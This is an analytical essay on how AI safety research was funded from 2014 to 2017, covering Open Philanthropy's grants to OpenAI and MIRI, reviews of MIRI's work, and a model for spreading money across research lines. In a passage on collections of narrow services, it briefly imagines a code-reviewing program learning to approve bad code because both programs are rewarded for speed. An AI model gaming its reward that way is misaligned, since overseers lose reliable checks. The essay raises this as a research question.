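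The Future of Humanity Institute is also hard to classify. Farquhar counted its work as strategy, although Armstrong's research there on interruptible agents was technical. If a quarter of the institute's $1.2m budget for 2016 had gone to such work, the effective number for that year would still be 3.2. The figure for 2015 is less certain, because Farquhar counted $150,000 for OpenAI, which existed for only a few weeks that year. Without that money, the effective number would be 1.6.

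MIRI's share of the four largest technical teams was similar by headcount and by money. It had 52% of their money and 56% of their researchers, assuming DeepMind had 3.5 safety researchers at the end of 2016, and OpenAI and Google Brain had the 1.5 and 0.5 that Farquhar's budgets imply. But most of DeepMind's safety researchers had joined right at the end of the year, so they did less work in 2016 than 3.5 researchers would have done in a full year.

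Farquhar also warned that money can be a poor measure of effort. If a lightly funded researcher at a non-profit moved to OpenAI, the cost in his figures would rise about tenfold, even if the research stayed the same. The distortion is smaller when comparing companies with MIRI, because MIRI's budget came to $250,000 per research fellow.

The distortion is probably greater for universities. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the FLI round and found that many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. Small awards could still contribute to important work. FLI lists *Logical Induction* and the paper with the coffee-making robot among the results of its programme. But Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some applicants would describe their existing research as safety work and carry on as before. If that happened often, the totals for assistance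 games and robustness are too high.

### The large grants of 2016 and 2017

Farquhar finished his survey just before Open Philanthropy made its largest grant in the field. In March 2017 it recommended $30m for OpenAI, nearly four times his estimate for all technical safety research from 2014 to 2016. Its main technical grants of 2016 and 2017 were:

| Recipient | Date | Total | Years | Average per year |
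|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30m | 3 | $10m |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75m | 3 | $1.25m |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.56m | 5 | $1.11m |
| Bengio, Pineau and Precup, Montreal | July 2017 | $2.4m | 4 | $0.60m |
| Levine and Dragan, Berkeley | October 2017 | $1.45m | 4 | $0.36m |
| Liang, Stanford | From July 2017 | $1.34m | 4 | $0.33m |

OpenAI gets 81% of the yearly money in the first three rows and 73% of the money in all six. But most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI, as Open Philanthropy (2017) explained when it announced the grant. The grant was for general support, and Open Philanthropy expected to benefit mainly from a partnership with OpenAI.

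One could therefore count either the full $10m a year or only OpenAI's safety research, which Farquhar had forecast at $450,000 for 2017.

The other grants are easier to classify:

- MIRI's grant goes under formal agent theory. Open Philanthropy (2017) meant it to cover about half of the institute's budget.
- The Berkeley centre's grant goes under assistance games.
- Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal was one of the leading academic laboratories in deep learning. Open Philanthropy (2017) left the group free to choose its safety projects, so its grant goes with deep reinforcement learning only for want of a better place.
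- Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan initially planned to study how robots misbehave when designers give them the wrong objective. Their grant also goes under deep reinforcement learning, though Dragan's earlier work on assistance games would justify putting it there.
- Percy Liang's topics included hostile inputs, verification and systems that know when they are unsure, so his grant goes under robustness.

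| Line | With OpenAI's whole grant | With OpenAI's safety research only |
|---|---|---|
| Formal agent theory | 9% | 30% |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 80% | 34% |
| Assistance games | 8% | 27% |
| Robustness | 2% | 8% |
| **Effective number of lines** | **1.5** | **3.4** |

The first column better shows what Open Philanthropy bet on, because it chose to put $30m that it could have spent elsewhere into a laboratory working mainly on deep learning. The second column is closer to the safety research the grants made possible, although nobody outside OpenAI could know how much extra safety work the money would produce. If the grant had tripled OpenAI's safety spending to $1.35m a year, the effective number in the second column would be 3.0. The rest of the money still mattered to the other lines of research, because it could speed up deep learning.

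Yearly averages can also overstate how quickly a new group spends its money. Stuart Russell thought that, with full funding, the Berkeley centre could spend $1.5–2m in its first year and eventually about $7m a year. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave only a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2m a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Farquhar forecast $500,000 for 2017, less than half the grant's yearly average. Russell had other money for his own research, including about $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and $1.5m over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust.

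University grants paid for far more people per dollar than company budgets did. According to Open Philanthropy, Levine and Dragan would each spend about a fifth of their time on their project, with help from four graduate students. Liang would also spend a fifth of his time on his, and Open Philanthropy expected his grant to support about three students. Together, the two grants would pay for the equivalent of 7.6 full-time people for about $700,000 a year, or $92,000 each, compared with $300,000 for a company researcher. Most of them would be students with little experience of safety research, so the comparison overstates the universities' advantage. Still, these two projects would count for much more if measured in people rather than dollars.

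Open Philanthropy also made grants that don't fit into the four lines. It gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute $1,995,425 in March 2017 (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017). It gave $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hired support staff for the Berkeley centre (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, 2017).

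### What received little or nothing

A field could divide its money equally among four lines and still neglect a kind of AI that none of them covers.

None of the projects Farquhar listed was mainly about the safety of systems trained on text. Two of Open Philanthropy's grants came close. Liang was considering how people could tell a machine its goals in conversation, using English or a specially designed language. The Berkeley centre might study how machines could learn values from text and video. Both projects would use language to help a machine understand what people want, but neither started from the possibility that predicting text might itself produce a generally capable system.

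A team working on that possibility in 2017 would have had only weak systems to study. It could have trained a network to predict text, then tested whether the network distinguished outcomes people describe as good from those they describe as bad. It could also have checked when the network continued a harmful passage with more harmful text, and whether training it on human comparisons of its answers could change this. At Farquhar's rate, two company researchers would have cost $600,000 a year, including their computing. Judging by OpenAI's disappointing prototype from mid-2017, such a team might have produced little in its first year.

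Interpretability is research on what the parts of a trained network do and how they produce its behaviour. The only such work in Farquhar's figures for 2016 was Olah's share of the half post at Google Brain. Even if the full $150,000 for that half post counts as interpretability, it was only 3% of technical spending.

Researchers already had some methods to build on. They could adjust an image step by step until it activated a chosen unit as strongly as possible, which gives a rough idea of what the unit responds to. They could also compare a unit's activity with a known property of the input, as with OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", and change the unit's value to see whether the output changed as expected. A larger programme would have extended these methods from single units to whole networks, and from image models to agents. It would also have needed ways to test whether an appealing explanation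 was true.

Other projects had a related aim but different methods. Manuela Veloso's award was for robots that could explain their choices, using records of what they had sensed and done. Such explanations could help a person correct a robot even if they didn't show how a neural network works. In May 2016, 20 people from several institutions attended MIRI's two-day workshop on transparency. There was also outside money from DARPA's programme on "explainable artificial intelligence", which Farquhar's survey would have left out.

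Interpretability research would have been useful for any trained network, including one that learned from text, so this gap matters more than its small place in the accounts suggests. Funders put more into it after 2017. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018), a project on robustness and interpretability received $1.145m in November 2018.

**Brain-like designs.** The only project was Seth Herd's. His $98,400 award was about a third of Farquhar's assumed yearly cost of a company researcher. Herd used a neural network model of human decision-making to study what might go wrong if engineers copied the brain's system of motivation. He wanted to know whether such a system's motives and concepts would change as it learned. For example, a machine that values a person's approval might come to value smiles instead, or it might keep the same goal but start to count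 photographs of smiling people as approval.

Nobody on Farquhar's list worked on making brain emulations safe. Researchers could have begun with simulations of simple nervous systems, testing which copying errors change an animal's behaviour and whether those errors are easy to detect. This work would have needed neuroscientists, but existing safety groups employed mainly mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists.

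The project closest to research on AI as a collection of services was David Parkes's at Harvard, which received $200,000 and which Farquhar counted as strategy. Parkes imagined a huge number of AI systems with different owners, and wanted to design rules under which each system would benefit from acting in ways that are good for everyone. Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan received another $200,000 to study how trading programs could destabilise financial markets. If both awards counted as technical research on services, this kind of AI would have received about 3% of technical spending in 2016.

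Neither award funded a study of what happens when many narrow programs together do most human work. Researchers could have built small versions of such a system from the programs of the time. If one program writes software, another reviews it, and training rewards both for finishing quickly, the reviewer may learn to approve bad code even though each program works well by its own measure. Experiments could have tested whether separate rewards, limited access to information or an independent reviewer would prevent this.

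These gaps would have been cheap to fill. The $10m that OpenAI was to receive each year could have paid for about 30 projects the size of Liang's. Finding people to run them would have been much harder. Even Bengio told Open Philanthropy that he could make good use of only $400,000 a year for safety research.

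## How funders chose, and what they said about diversity

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Open Philanthropy made most of the period's grants for safety research. FLI chose its grantees through a competition, while Open Philanthropy's staff picked organisations one at a time and published their reasons, so outsiders could see how much the staff valued having several kinds of research.

### A competition and a new centre

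After its conference in January 2015, FLI received $10m from Elon Musk and invited proposals for about $6m of it. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and 37 projects won awards. AI experts reviewed the first round, and a panel made the final choice in late June.

One of Open Philanthropy's programme officers read the competition's first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, and concluded that $6m would leave a number of promising projects unfunded. Open Philanthropy's contribution then paid for all the remaining proposals that the panel rated as the strongest. Open Philanthropy thought it was "premature" to be confident about which research directions would matter once AI became dangerous, so it hoped the competition would attract experts from varied backgrounds and widen the range of approaches. It favoured some directions, including transparency and systems that can judge their own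 uncertainty, but with low confidence.

FLI told finalists in its grant competition that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long application less worthwhile. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this helped to explain why deep learning was under-represented. The tilt towards other methods may therefore have been partly an accident of the application rules, and not only a deliberate hedge.

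Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI for a different reason. It wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field, and had found that successful philanthropic efforts to build fields very often included founding university centres. It expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build a career in it. It also knew of no other mainstream academic as senior as Stuart Russell who was so focused on the risks of advanced AI. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7–10m, but Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the outcome, because the decision was months away, competition was intense, and it thought secure long-term funding would help him recruit.

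These reasons would hold even if assistance games were not the most promising line of research. The grant could be worthwhile even if assistance games produced nothing useful, because students who trained at Berkeley could later work on other safety problems. But a funder who wants to build a field will tend to choose people whom mainstream researchers already respect, which favours mainstream methods.

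### The review of MIRI

MIRI's research was harder to judge because it often didn't belong to any one academic field, so Open Philanthropy organised an extensive review in 2016. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and one with how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to find out what an additional researcher would contribute and partly to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have worked on.

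Christiano, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt served as technical advisers, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI still wanted to keep the fifth result, logical induction, confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey saw a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, especially how it would help make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

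Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that MIRI's theoretical research had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative, because some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable if someone pursued it effectively. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI (AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution) within 20 years.

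Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem-proving software. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If so, their opinions were weak evidence. Suppose a funder initially thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made good progress, and expects a reviewer to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it hasn't. If the reviewer is unimpressed, the funder should lower the chance of good progress only to 47%. If the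 reviewer is enthusiastic, the funder should raise it to 67%. However, any group with poor results could make the same prediction. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

### Why MIRI received $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5m a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. After the review, it could see a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5m a year. It chose $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal the next year, because that amount best signalled that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it to the point of meeting all its needs. It expected to give similar amounts to good academic groups, though not to the very best.

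Open Philanthropy gave MIRI money partly for reasons that had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about aligning AI since at least 2001, when very few others were, and had inspired or helped other researchers. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's senior staff deserved some compensation for the large amount of time they had spent on the review, and it hoped MIRI's new machine-learning agenda would produce better results. But it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, and that only one of MIRI's staff had much practical experience of machine learning.

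Open Philanthropy's other reasons bear directly on how to spread money. It was unsure of its verdict, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. If the work was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable, because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for it. MIRI would also add to the supply of safety researchers, generally without drawing them away from leading AI laboratories.

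Open Philanthropy also argued for intellectual diversity. MIRI assigned an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents and was pessimistic about finding safety measures that work in general. Open Philanthropy thought that the field would benefit if some people concentrated on how standard approaches could go wrong, and that MIRI might be especially good at this.

That is an argument for supporting people with a different outlook, which is useful even if everyone works on the same kind of AI. Hedging against the wrong paradigm requires a different argument, that MIRI's theory would be valuable if deep learning did not come first. The advisers' strongest objection was that the theory would be of little use if deep learning succeeded soon, but we should expect that of a hedge. Its usefulness otherwise matters more, and Open Philanthropy published no separate estimate of this in 2016.

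### Dewey's advice and the renewal

In his 2017 assessment, Dewey came closer to treating MIRI as a hedge. He gave formal agent theory only about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, but he considered three practical questions about funding it.

Dewey first asked how much a grant would help build the field. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the long-term risks. Formal agent theory did badly by this criterion because few AI researchers were interested in it. It did much better on replaceability, since other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. More money could also expand this work at MIRI, whereas other technical safety projects had usually needed a lot of staff time as well.

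Dewey concluded that the theory should have enough support to keep producing evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to become interested. People would then be reasonably likely to find out if it was more important than it seemed. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about funding its growth. His reasoning resembles the case for small early grants that keep a team going until a funder knows more. It also makes sense given what others were spending, since formal agent theory already had about 40% of the money in the four lines in 2016.

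In October 2017 Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its support for MIRI to $3.75m over three years, sooner than it had planned. The main reason was that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had impressed at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

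Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", because it was so different from other safety research. This is much closer to the reasoning for funding a hedge, which can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail.

Open Philanthropy could reasonably take one enthusiastic expert seriously if reviewers were usually unimpressed even by good work. The review would be weaker evidence if Open Philanthropy had approached many experts before finding one who liked the work. It didn't publish how many it had asked.

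The size of the grant also depended on other donors. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the $1.25m a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's budget, so that the organisation would not become too dependent on it. As a result, MIRI's fundraising helped determine how much Open Philanthropy spent on formal agent theory, however likely its staff thought the theory was to be useful.

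### A board seat at OpenAI

Seven months before the MIRI renewal, Open Philanthropy made a grant eight times as large to OpenAI. OpenAI had originally approached it about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) responded by proposing a partnership, with $30m over three years for OpenAI's general budget. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, as long as there was promising work to do.

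Open Philanthropy believed that work on AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than organisations that only worked on reducing risk. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two that best combined top researchers, leading work and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. A close relationship with one of them could also make safety research more respectable and improve the career prospects of those doing it.

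Open Philanthropy also preferred flexibility to any particular line of research. It found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to many different situations. Uncertainty about which research would matter had been a reason to support a wide range of projects in 2015, but by 2017 similar uncertainty had become a reason to make one very large grant to an organisation that could change direction.

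The partnership with OpenAI left open which safety problems to work on, but it was still largely a bet on deep learning. Karnofsky could urge OpenAI to take up new safety problems as deep learning developed. If a different kind of AI came first, however, a different laboratory might well build it, and the board seat would then be much less useful. Flexibility about research problems can replace support for work on several kinds of AI only if the funded organisation would still be important after a change of paradigm.

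Suppose there was a 30% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, a 30% chance that OpenAI would then be a leading developer, and a 20% chance that the holder of the board seat could change a crucial decision. The chance of all three is 1.8%. If the chance to change that decision were the grant's only benefit, the change would have to do about 56 times as much good as $30m of other safety grants for the grant to match them. That is possible if the decision could prevent a catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy also expected other benefits, such as a better understanding of AI research. But these probabilities are guesses, and halving any one of them would double the good that the change had to do.

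The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, thought Open Philanthropy was putting its reputation behind OpenAI in return for a board seat. Some people had called the seat cheap because Open Philanthropy's $30m was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman answered that if the money mattered so little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. In the discussion that followed, he added that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that he believed would increase the risk from AI.

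One commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talented people it wanted, so it hardly needed anyone's approval. Another pointed out that OpenAI might not yet have received most of the promised money, which would make $30m a much larger share of what it could spend. Hoffman worried mainly that people who joined the field later would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume that experts approved of it.

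Hoffman was right that the grant could cost more than $30m, because an endorsement can attract people and money to an organisation long afterwards. But he did not estimate how large this effect would be, or compare it with what a board member might achieve. Open Philanthropy also disagreed with him about whether helping OpenAI grow was harmful, because it thought general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial even without the partnership.

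Later evidence supported the commenter who doubted the promised money. Richard Ngo cited a news report that OpenAI had received only $133m of the $1 billion in donations. Open Philanthropy's share would then have been over 20%, not 3%. Karnofsky left the board after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to found Anthropic, a competing AI company. In November 2023 the remaining board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days. Karnofsky has since accepted that, other things being equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he has defended the board seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage.

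These events don't show that making the grant in 2017 was a mistake. One of its defenders pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave him a good chance of staying out, so even then the board's weakness was not obvious. But Open Philanthropy knew in 2017 that its influence was uncertain, since it planned to check whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

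### Criticism from Yudkowsky and Ngo

In December 2025, Yudkowsky argued that mistaken beliefs had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding before ChatGPT. As he understood it, the organisation expected general AI to be at least 30 years away and put the chance that AI would ruin humanity below 10%. He invited people to show that anyone with more alarming views had been able to direct substantial funding. His main evidence for when the organisation expected general AI was a 2020 forecast, which can't show what guided the grants of 2016 and 2017.

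Karnofsky replied that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if AI was only ten, five or three years away. He also argued that people can make good decisions without excellent forecasts, just as a trader can hedge against unwanted risks without working out the full range of prices a share might reach. In another reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter recalled that when the subject came up in 2017, close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected general AI in 10 to 20 years.

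Documents from the time support Karnofsky on timelines. The possibility of transformative AI within 20 years was central to the case for the OpenAI grant. It also counted against MIRI, because the advisers thought formal agent theory was least likely to help if deep learning succeeded that soon. A funder who was sure that AI was a long way off might therefore have viewed MIRI more favorably. Yudkowsky has a stronger case on the chance of catastrophe, since Open Philanthropy described MIRI's estimate as unusually high and evidently didn't share it.

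Yudkowsky also thought that a funder's opinions could narrow a field even if the funder gave no explicit instructions. Researchers would guess what the funder wanted to hear, and those who already agreed with it would be more likely to get money. A researcher who had worked at the Berkeley centre remembered the opposite problem. He asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and they refused to give it because they didn't want grant recipients to adapt to it. Withholding views would reduce the pressure to agree, but it wouldn't stop Open Philanthropy from choosing people who already agreed with it.

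In 2026 Ngo argued that the size of Open Philanthropy's grants reflected conventional prestige. He pointed out that Karnofsky heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but did not take them seriously for years, partly because few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. After Karnofsky changed his mind, he gave most of the money to prestigious institutions and relatively little to the people who had been right earlier. By Ngo's count, Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2017 included $30m for OpenAI, almost $10m for groups at universities and $3.75m for MIRI. Ngo thought a funder willing to take risks for a small chance of great success should have given MIRI more than it could use.

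Prestige mattered to Open Philanthropy, which valued Russell's standing in his field and changed its mind about MIRI because of a reviewer with an outstanding reputation in machine learning. But Ngo overstated his case when he described the first MIRI grant as largely compensation for taking part in the review, since Open Philanthropy had said that taking part would not justify the full amount. He also accused Dewey of deferring to researchers who didn't yet take advanced AI seriously. This fairly describes Dewey's argument about building the field, but on the quality of the research Dewey relied most on the technical advisers, who took the risks very seriously.

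Being right about a problem is also weak evidence of being right about its solution. Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer and early contributor to LessWrong, objected that Ngo had left out MIRI's strategic mistakes. MIRI had once planned for a small team, with perhaps only one philosopher, to build a "friendly" AI that would improve itself. Dai thought a larger grant in 2016 would have funded an attempt at this.

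Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai cited a plan MIRI had stated around 2013, and said he could not remember or find a clear retraction until much later. He also recalled a former MIRI researcher telling him, some time after 2016, that the institute was recruiting for a serious attempt to build general AI. He later added that by 2016 MIRI was moving, or had already moved, towards a more limited system for a specific task. Ngo answered that the plan would at least have failed safely, because MIRI intended to solve the theoretical problems first.

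Dai's evidence about 2016 is thin. In the budget MIRI described to Open Philanthropy that year, extra money would have gone mainly to more researchers and support staff, and anything beyond that to prizes for solving open problems. His wider point still matters for a funder who wants variety, because a general grant to an unusual group may support both the only preparation for a neglected possibility and unusual plans that would do harm.

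### How independent were the advisers?

The four advisers who reviewed MIRI had recently written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other researchers. Open Philanthropy was comparing MIRI's agenda with other research it might fund, so it was asking people with their own agenda to judge a competing one. Dewey also relied heavily on Christiano's writing for his view that other research looked more promising.

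Advisers who share friends, training and assumptions are likely to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, the average of n advisers' opinions is only as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. Four advisers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but Open Philanthropy should have been less confident than if it had heard from four people with no ties to each other.

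There is little sign that the advisers simply favoured their own agendas. Christiano had the most developed alternative to MIRI's approach, yet he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. He had also worked with its researchers, so his connections could have biased him in either direction. Open Philanthropy published anonymous versions of all the outside reviews of MIRI's completed papers, and of the reviews by the three advisers who gave permission.

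Open Philanthropy brought in outside reviewers to help judge how much progress MIRI had made. They mostly agreed that the papers were unimpressive, and they had no obvious stake in *Concrete Problems*, so they provided a real check on the conclusion about progress. Open Philanthropy relied on its own staff and advisers for its other main conclusion, that the theory had little potential to make AI safer. That judgment was less independent, even though it mattered more for a hedge.

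Open Philanthropy would have struggled to find better judges. Few people in 2016 knew both the mathematics and the arguments about advanced AI, and most of them worked at MIRI, at groups seeking Open Philanthropy's money, or with the advisers themselves. A panel with no connections to the field would probably have understood much less. But Open Philanthropy could still have asked one adviser to make the best case for MIRI on the assumption that deep learning would not lead to advanced AI. This would have required no new experts, and it would have tested MIRI's theory in the situation where it was most likely to be useful.

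The OpenAI grant raised more serious concerns. By March 2017, Amodei and Christiano were both working at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed that they also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the most important organisations to work with. The main reason for the grant was a board seat, which Karnofsky himself would take.

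These connections don't prove that the decision was wrong, and someone with no ties to OpenAI could have found the argument about the next 20 years convincing. The ties may even have made the partnership more useful, since people who trust each other share information more easily. Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. This lets a funder make unusual grants that a committee might reject, but it also makes those individuals' friendships and blind spots matter more.

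A shortage of technical experts is a much weaker excuse here than in the MIRI review. The grant depended mainly on how much one board member could influence a well-funded laboratory, and on whether the money would speed up dangerous technology. People with experience of non-profit boards or technology companies could have helped answer both questions without understanding logical induction. Open Philanthropy talked to several other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories, before it made the grant, but it described no formal outside review. It had commissioned eight outside reviewers before giving MIRI one-sixtieth as much.

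## What a well-hedged portfolio would have looked like

Funders explained their grants one at a time, so judging the whole portfolio requires comparing it with the split a careful funder would have chosen if they had controlled all the money.

### A model with two worlds

Suppose there is a probability p that advanced AI will resemble the deep learning of 2017, and that otherwise it will work in some new way. Suppose also that a share t of alignment funding goes to formal agent theory and the rest goes to all other lines of research, grouped here as machine-learning research.

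The simple proportional rule would give theory a share of 1 − p, because it treats each kind of research as useless in the other's world. Some spillover is more realistic. In the deep-learning world, let a dollar of theory do a fraction u of the good that a dollar of machine-learning research does. In the new world, let a dollar of machine-learning research do a fraction v of the good that a dollar of theory does. If the whole budget is 1, the amount of useful work is

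- 1 − t + ut in the deep-learning world, and
- t + v(1 − t) in the new world.

With logarithmic returns, the funder wants the largest possible value of

p log[1 − (1 − u)t] + (1 − p) log[v + (1 − v)t].

At the best split, moving a little money to theory loses as much in one world as it gains in the other:

p(1 − u) / [1 − (1 − u)t] = (1 − p)(1 − v) / [v + (1 − v)t].

Solving for t gives

t = (1 − p)/(1 − u) − pv/(1 − v).

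If the answer is below 0, theory should get nothing, and if it is above 1, theory should get everything.

For example, if p is 0.7, u is 0.1, and machine-learning research is useless in the new world, theory should get 0.3/0.9, or 33%. If v is instead 0.2, the formula subtracts 0.7 × 0.25, and theory's share drops to 16%. The table gives more cases, all with u at 0.1.

| Probability of deep learning (p) | Theory's share if v = 0 | If v = 0.2 | If v = 0.4 |
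|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| 42.5% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| 60% | 44% | 29% | 4% |
| 70% | 33% | 16% | 0% |

Nobody measured u or v, so these values are only illustrations. A u of 0.1 is loosely in line with Dewey's low estimates for formal agent theory. The value of v is closer to a pure guess, and it matters a great deal when deep learning is likely.

### Working backwards from the money

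The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate how likely deep learning would have had to be for theory's actual share of the money to be the best one.

| Year | Theory's actual share | p that justifies it if v = 0 | If v = 0.2 | Defensible range for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 100% | At most 10% | At most 8% | 15–45% |
| 2015 | 70% | 37% | 30% | About 20–50% (interpolated) |
| 2016 | 40% | 64% | 52% | 25–60% |

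Spending everything on theory in 2014 therefore makes sense only if you thought deep learning was less likely than the evidence allowed. The share spent on theory in 2015 is well within what the evidence supported. In 2016 the field was, if anything, doing slightly too little theory if machine-learning research would be useless in the new world, and about the right amount if v was 0.2. MIRI planned that year to divide its own time equally between theory and machine learning, which would be best if p was 45–55%.

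Mistakes of this size did not cost much. If p is 30%, the middle of the 2014 range, and v is 0.2, the $0.95m that went to theory that year did as much good as $0.78m split in the best way. The difference is less than the cost of one MIRI research fellow. In 2016, with p at 42.5%, the actual split did as much good as the best split would have done with 98% of the money. Across the defensible range of p for that year, this figure never falls below about 86%, and it reaches 100% when p is 52%.

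### How much depended on u

If v is 0 and u is at least as large as p, the formula allocates the whole budget to theory. For example, someone who thought theory would be half as useful as machine-learning research even in a deep-learning world should have funded only theory until deep learning became more likely than not. They could have accepted every probability in the table above and still defended the 2014 spending.

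Much of the argument between MIRI and its critics was therefore about u, even when it seemed to be about what AI would look like. Soares thought that a good theory of logical uncertainty would help people who work with neural networks, as Bayesian probability does. Dewey doubted it. But MIRI's plans are hard to reconcile with a very high u. If u was 0.5 and v was 0, giving half the time to theory was best only if p was 75%, well above what MIRI seems to have believed in 2016. MIRI may have had other reasons to divide its time, such as its new staff's skills.

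The two-world model also overvalues theory in one respect, because it assumes that theory works whenever AI takes a new form. Dewey's figures are compatible with only a 40% chance of that. If p is 42.5% and v is 0, nothing the field could fund would help in the other 60% of new worlds, so those worlds should not affect the split. Deep learning then accounts for 65% of the remaining cases, and theory's best share falls from 64% to 39%, almost exactly what it received in 2016.

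The result changes again if machine-learning research keeps some value in every new world, including those in which theory fails. With v at 0.2, theory's best share is only 5%. A reasonable person in 2016 could have held either the assumption that gives 64% or the one that gives 5%, while assigning the same probability to deep learning. A benchmark for theory therefore has to be a wide range, and 25–50% of the field's money seems fair.

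### Dividing the machine-learning money

How to divide the rest depends partly on how many kinds of AI a line of research would be useful for, how much others already spend on it, and how much it duplicates another line.

Robustness research was useful for more kinds of AI than almost any other work, but mainstream funders already supported it. Suppose it would be useful in 70% of cases and interpretability in 60%, and that mainstream funders spent $2m on relevant robustness work on top of the $0.58m from safety funders, while interpretability had only the $150,000 for Google Brain's half post. Under logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is proportional to usefulness divided by spending, so a dollar for interpretability would be worth about 15 times as much as one for robustness. If DARPA's programme on explainable AI was already paying for $1m of relevant interpretability work,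 a dollar for interpretability would still be worth about twice as much.

The gap was visible at the time. The Future of Life Institute's map of possible safety research, last edited on 2 January 2017, has entries for visualisation, monitoring, detailed audit trails and the interpretability of "blackboxes".

Assistance games and deep reinforcement learning overlapped, since both included learning a reward from people's comparisons. If half of what DeepMind and OpenAI spent on safety also taught researchers something about learning what people want, assistance games effectively had $1.3m in 2016 instead of $0.59m. That weakens the case for a large increase in their funding. But overlap can be useful. Krakovna gave the example of telling an AI directly to keep the air breathable while also teaching it a general concept of harm that covers pollution. If the AI learned the general concept badly,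 the direct rule would still protect the air.

Collections of narrow services had a 5–15% chance of coming first but received very little research. Krakovna pointed out in 2017 that designers of a system with many parts could limit what each part can do and use some parts to check others. The main person she knew of who had explored the idea was Eric Drexler, whose recent work was not public. MIRI's theory was little help with such systems because it concentrated on a single unified agent.

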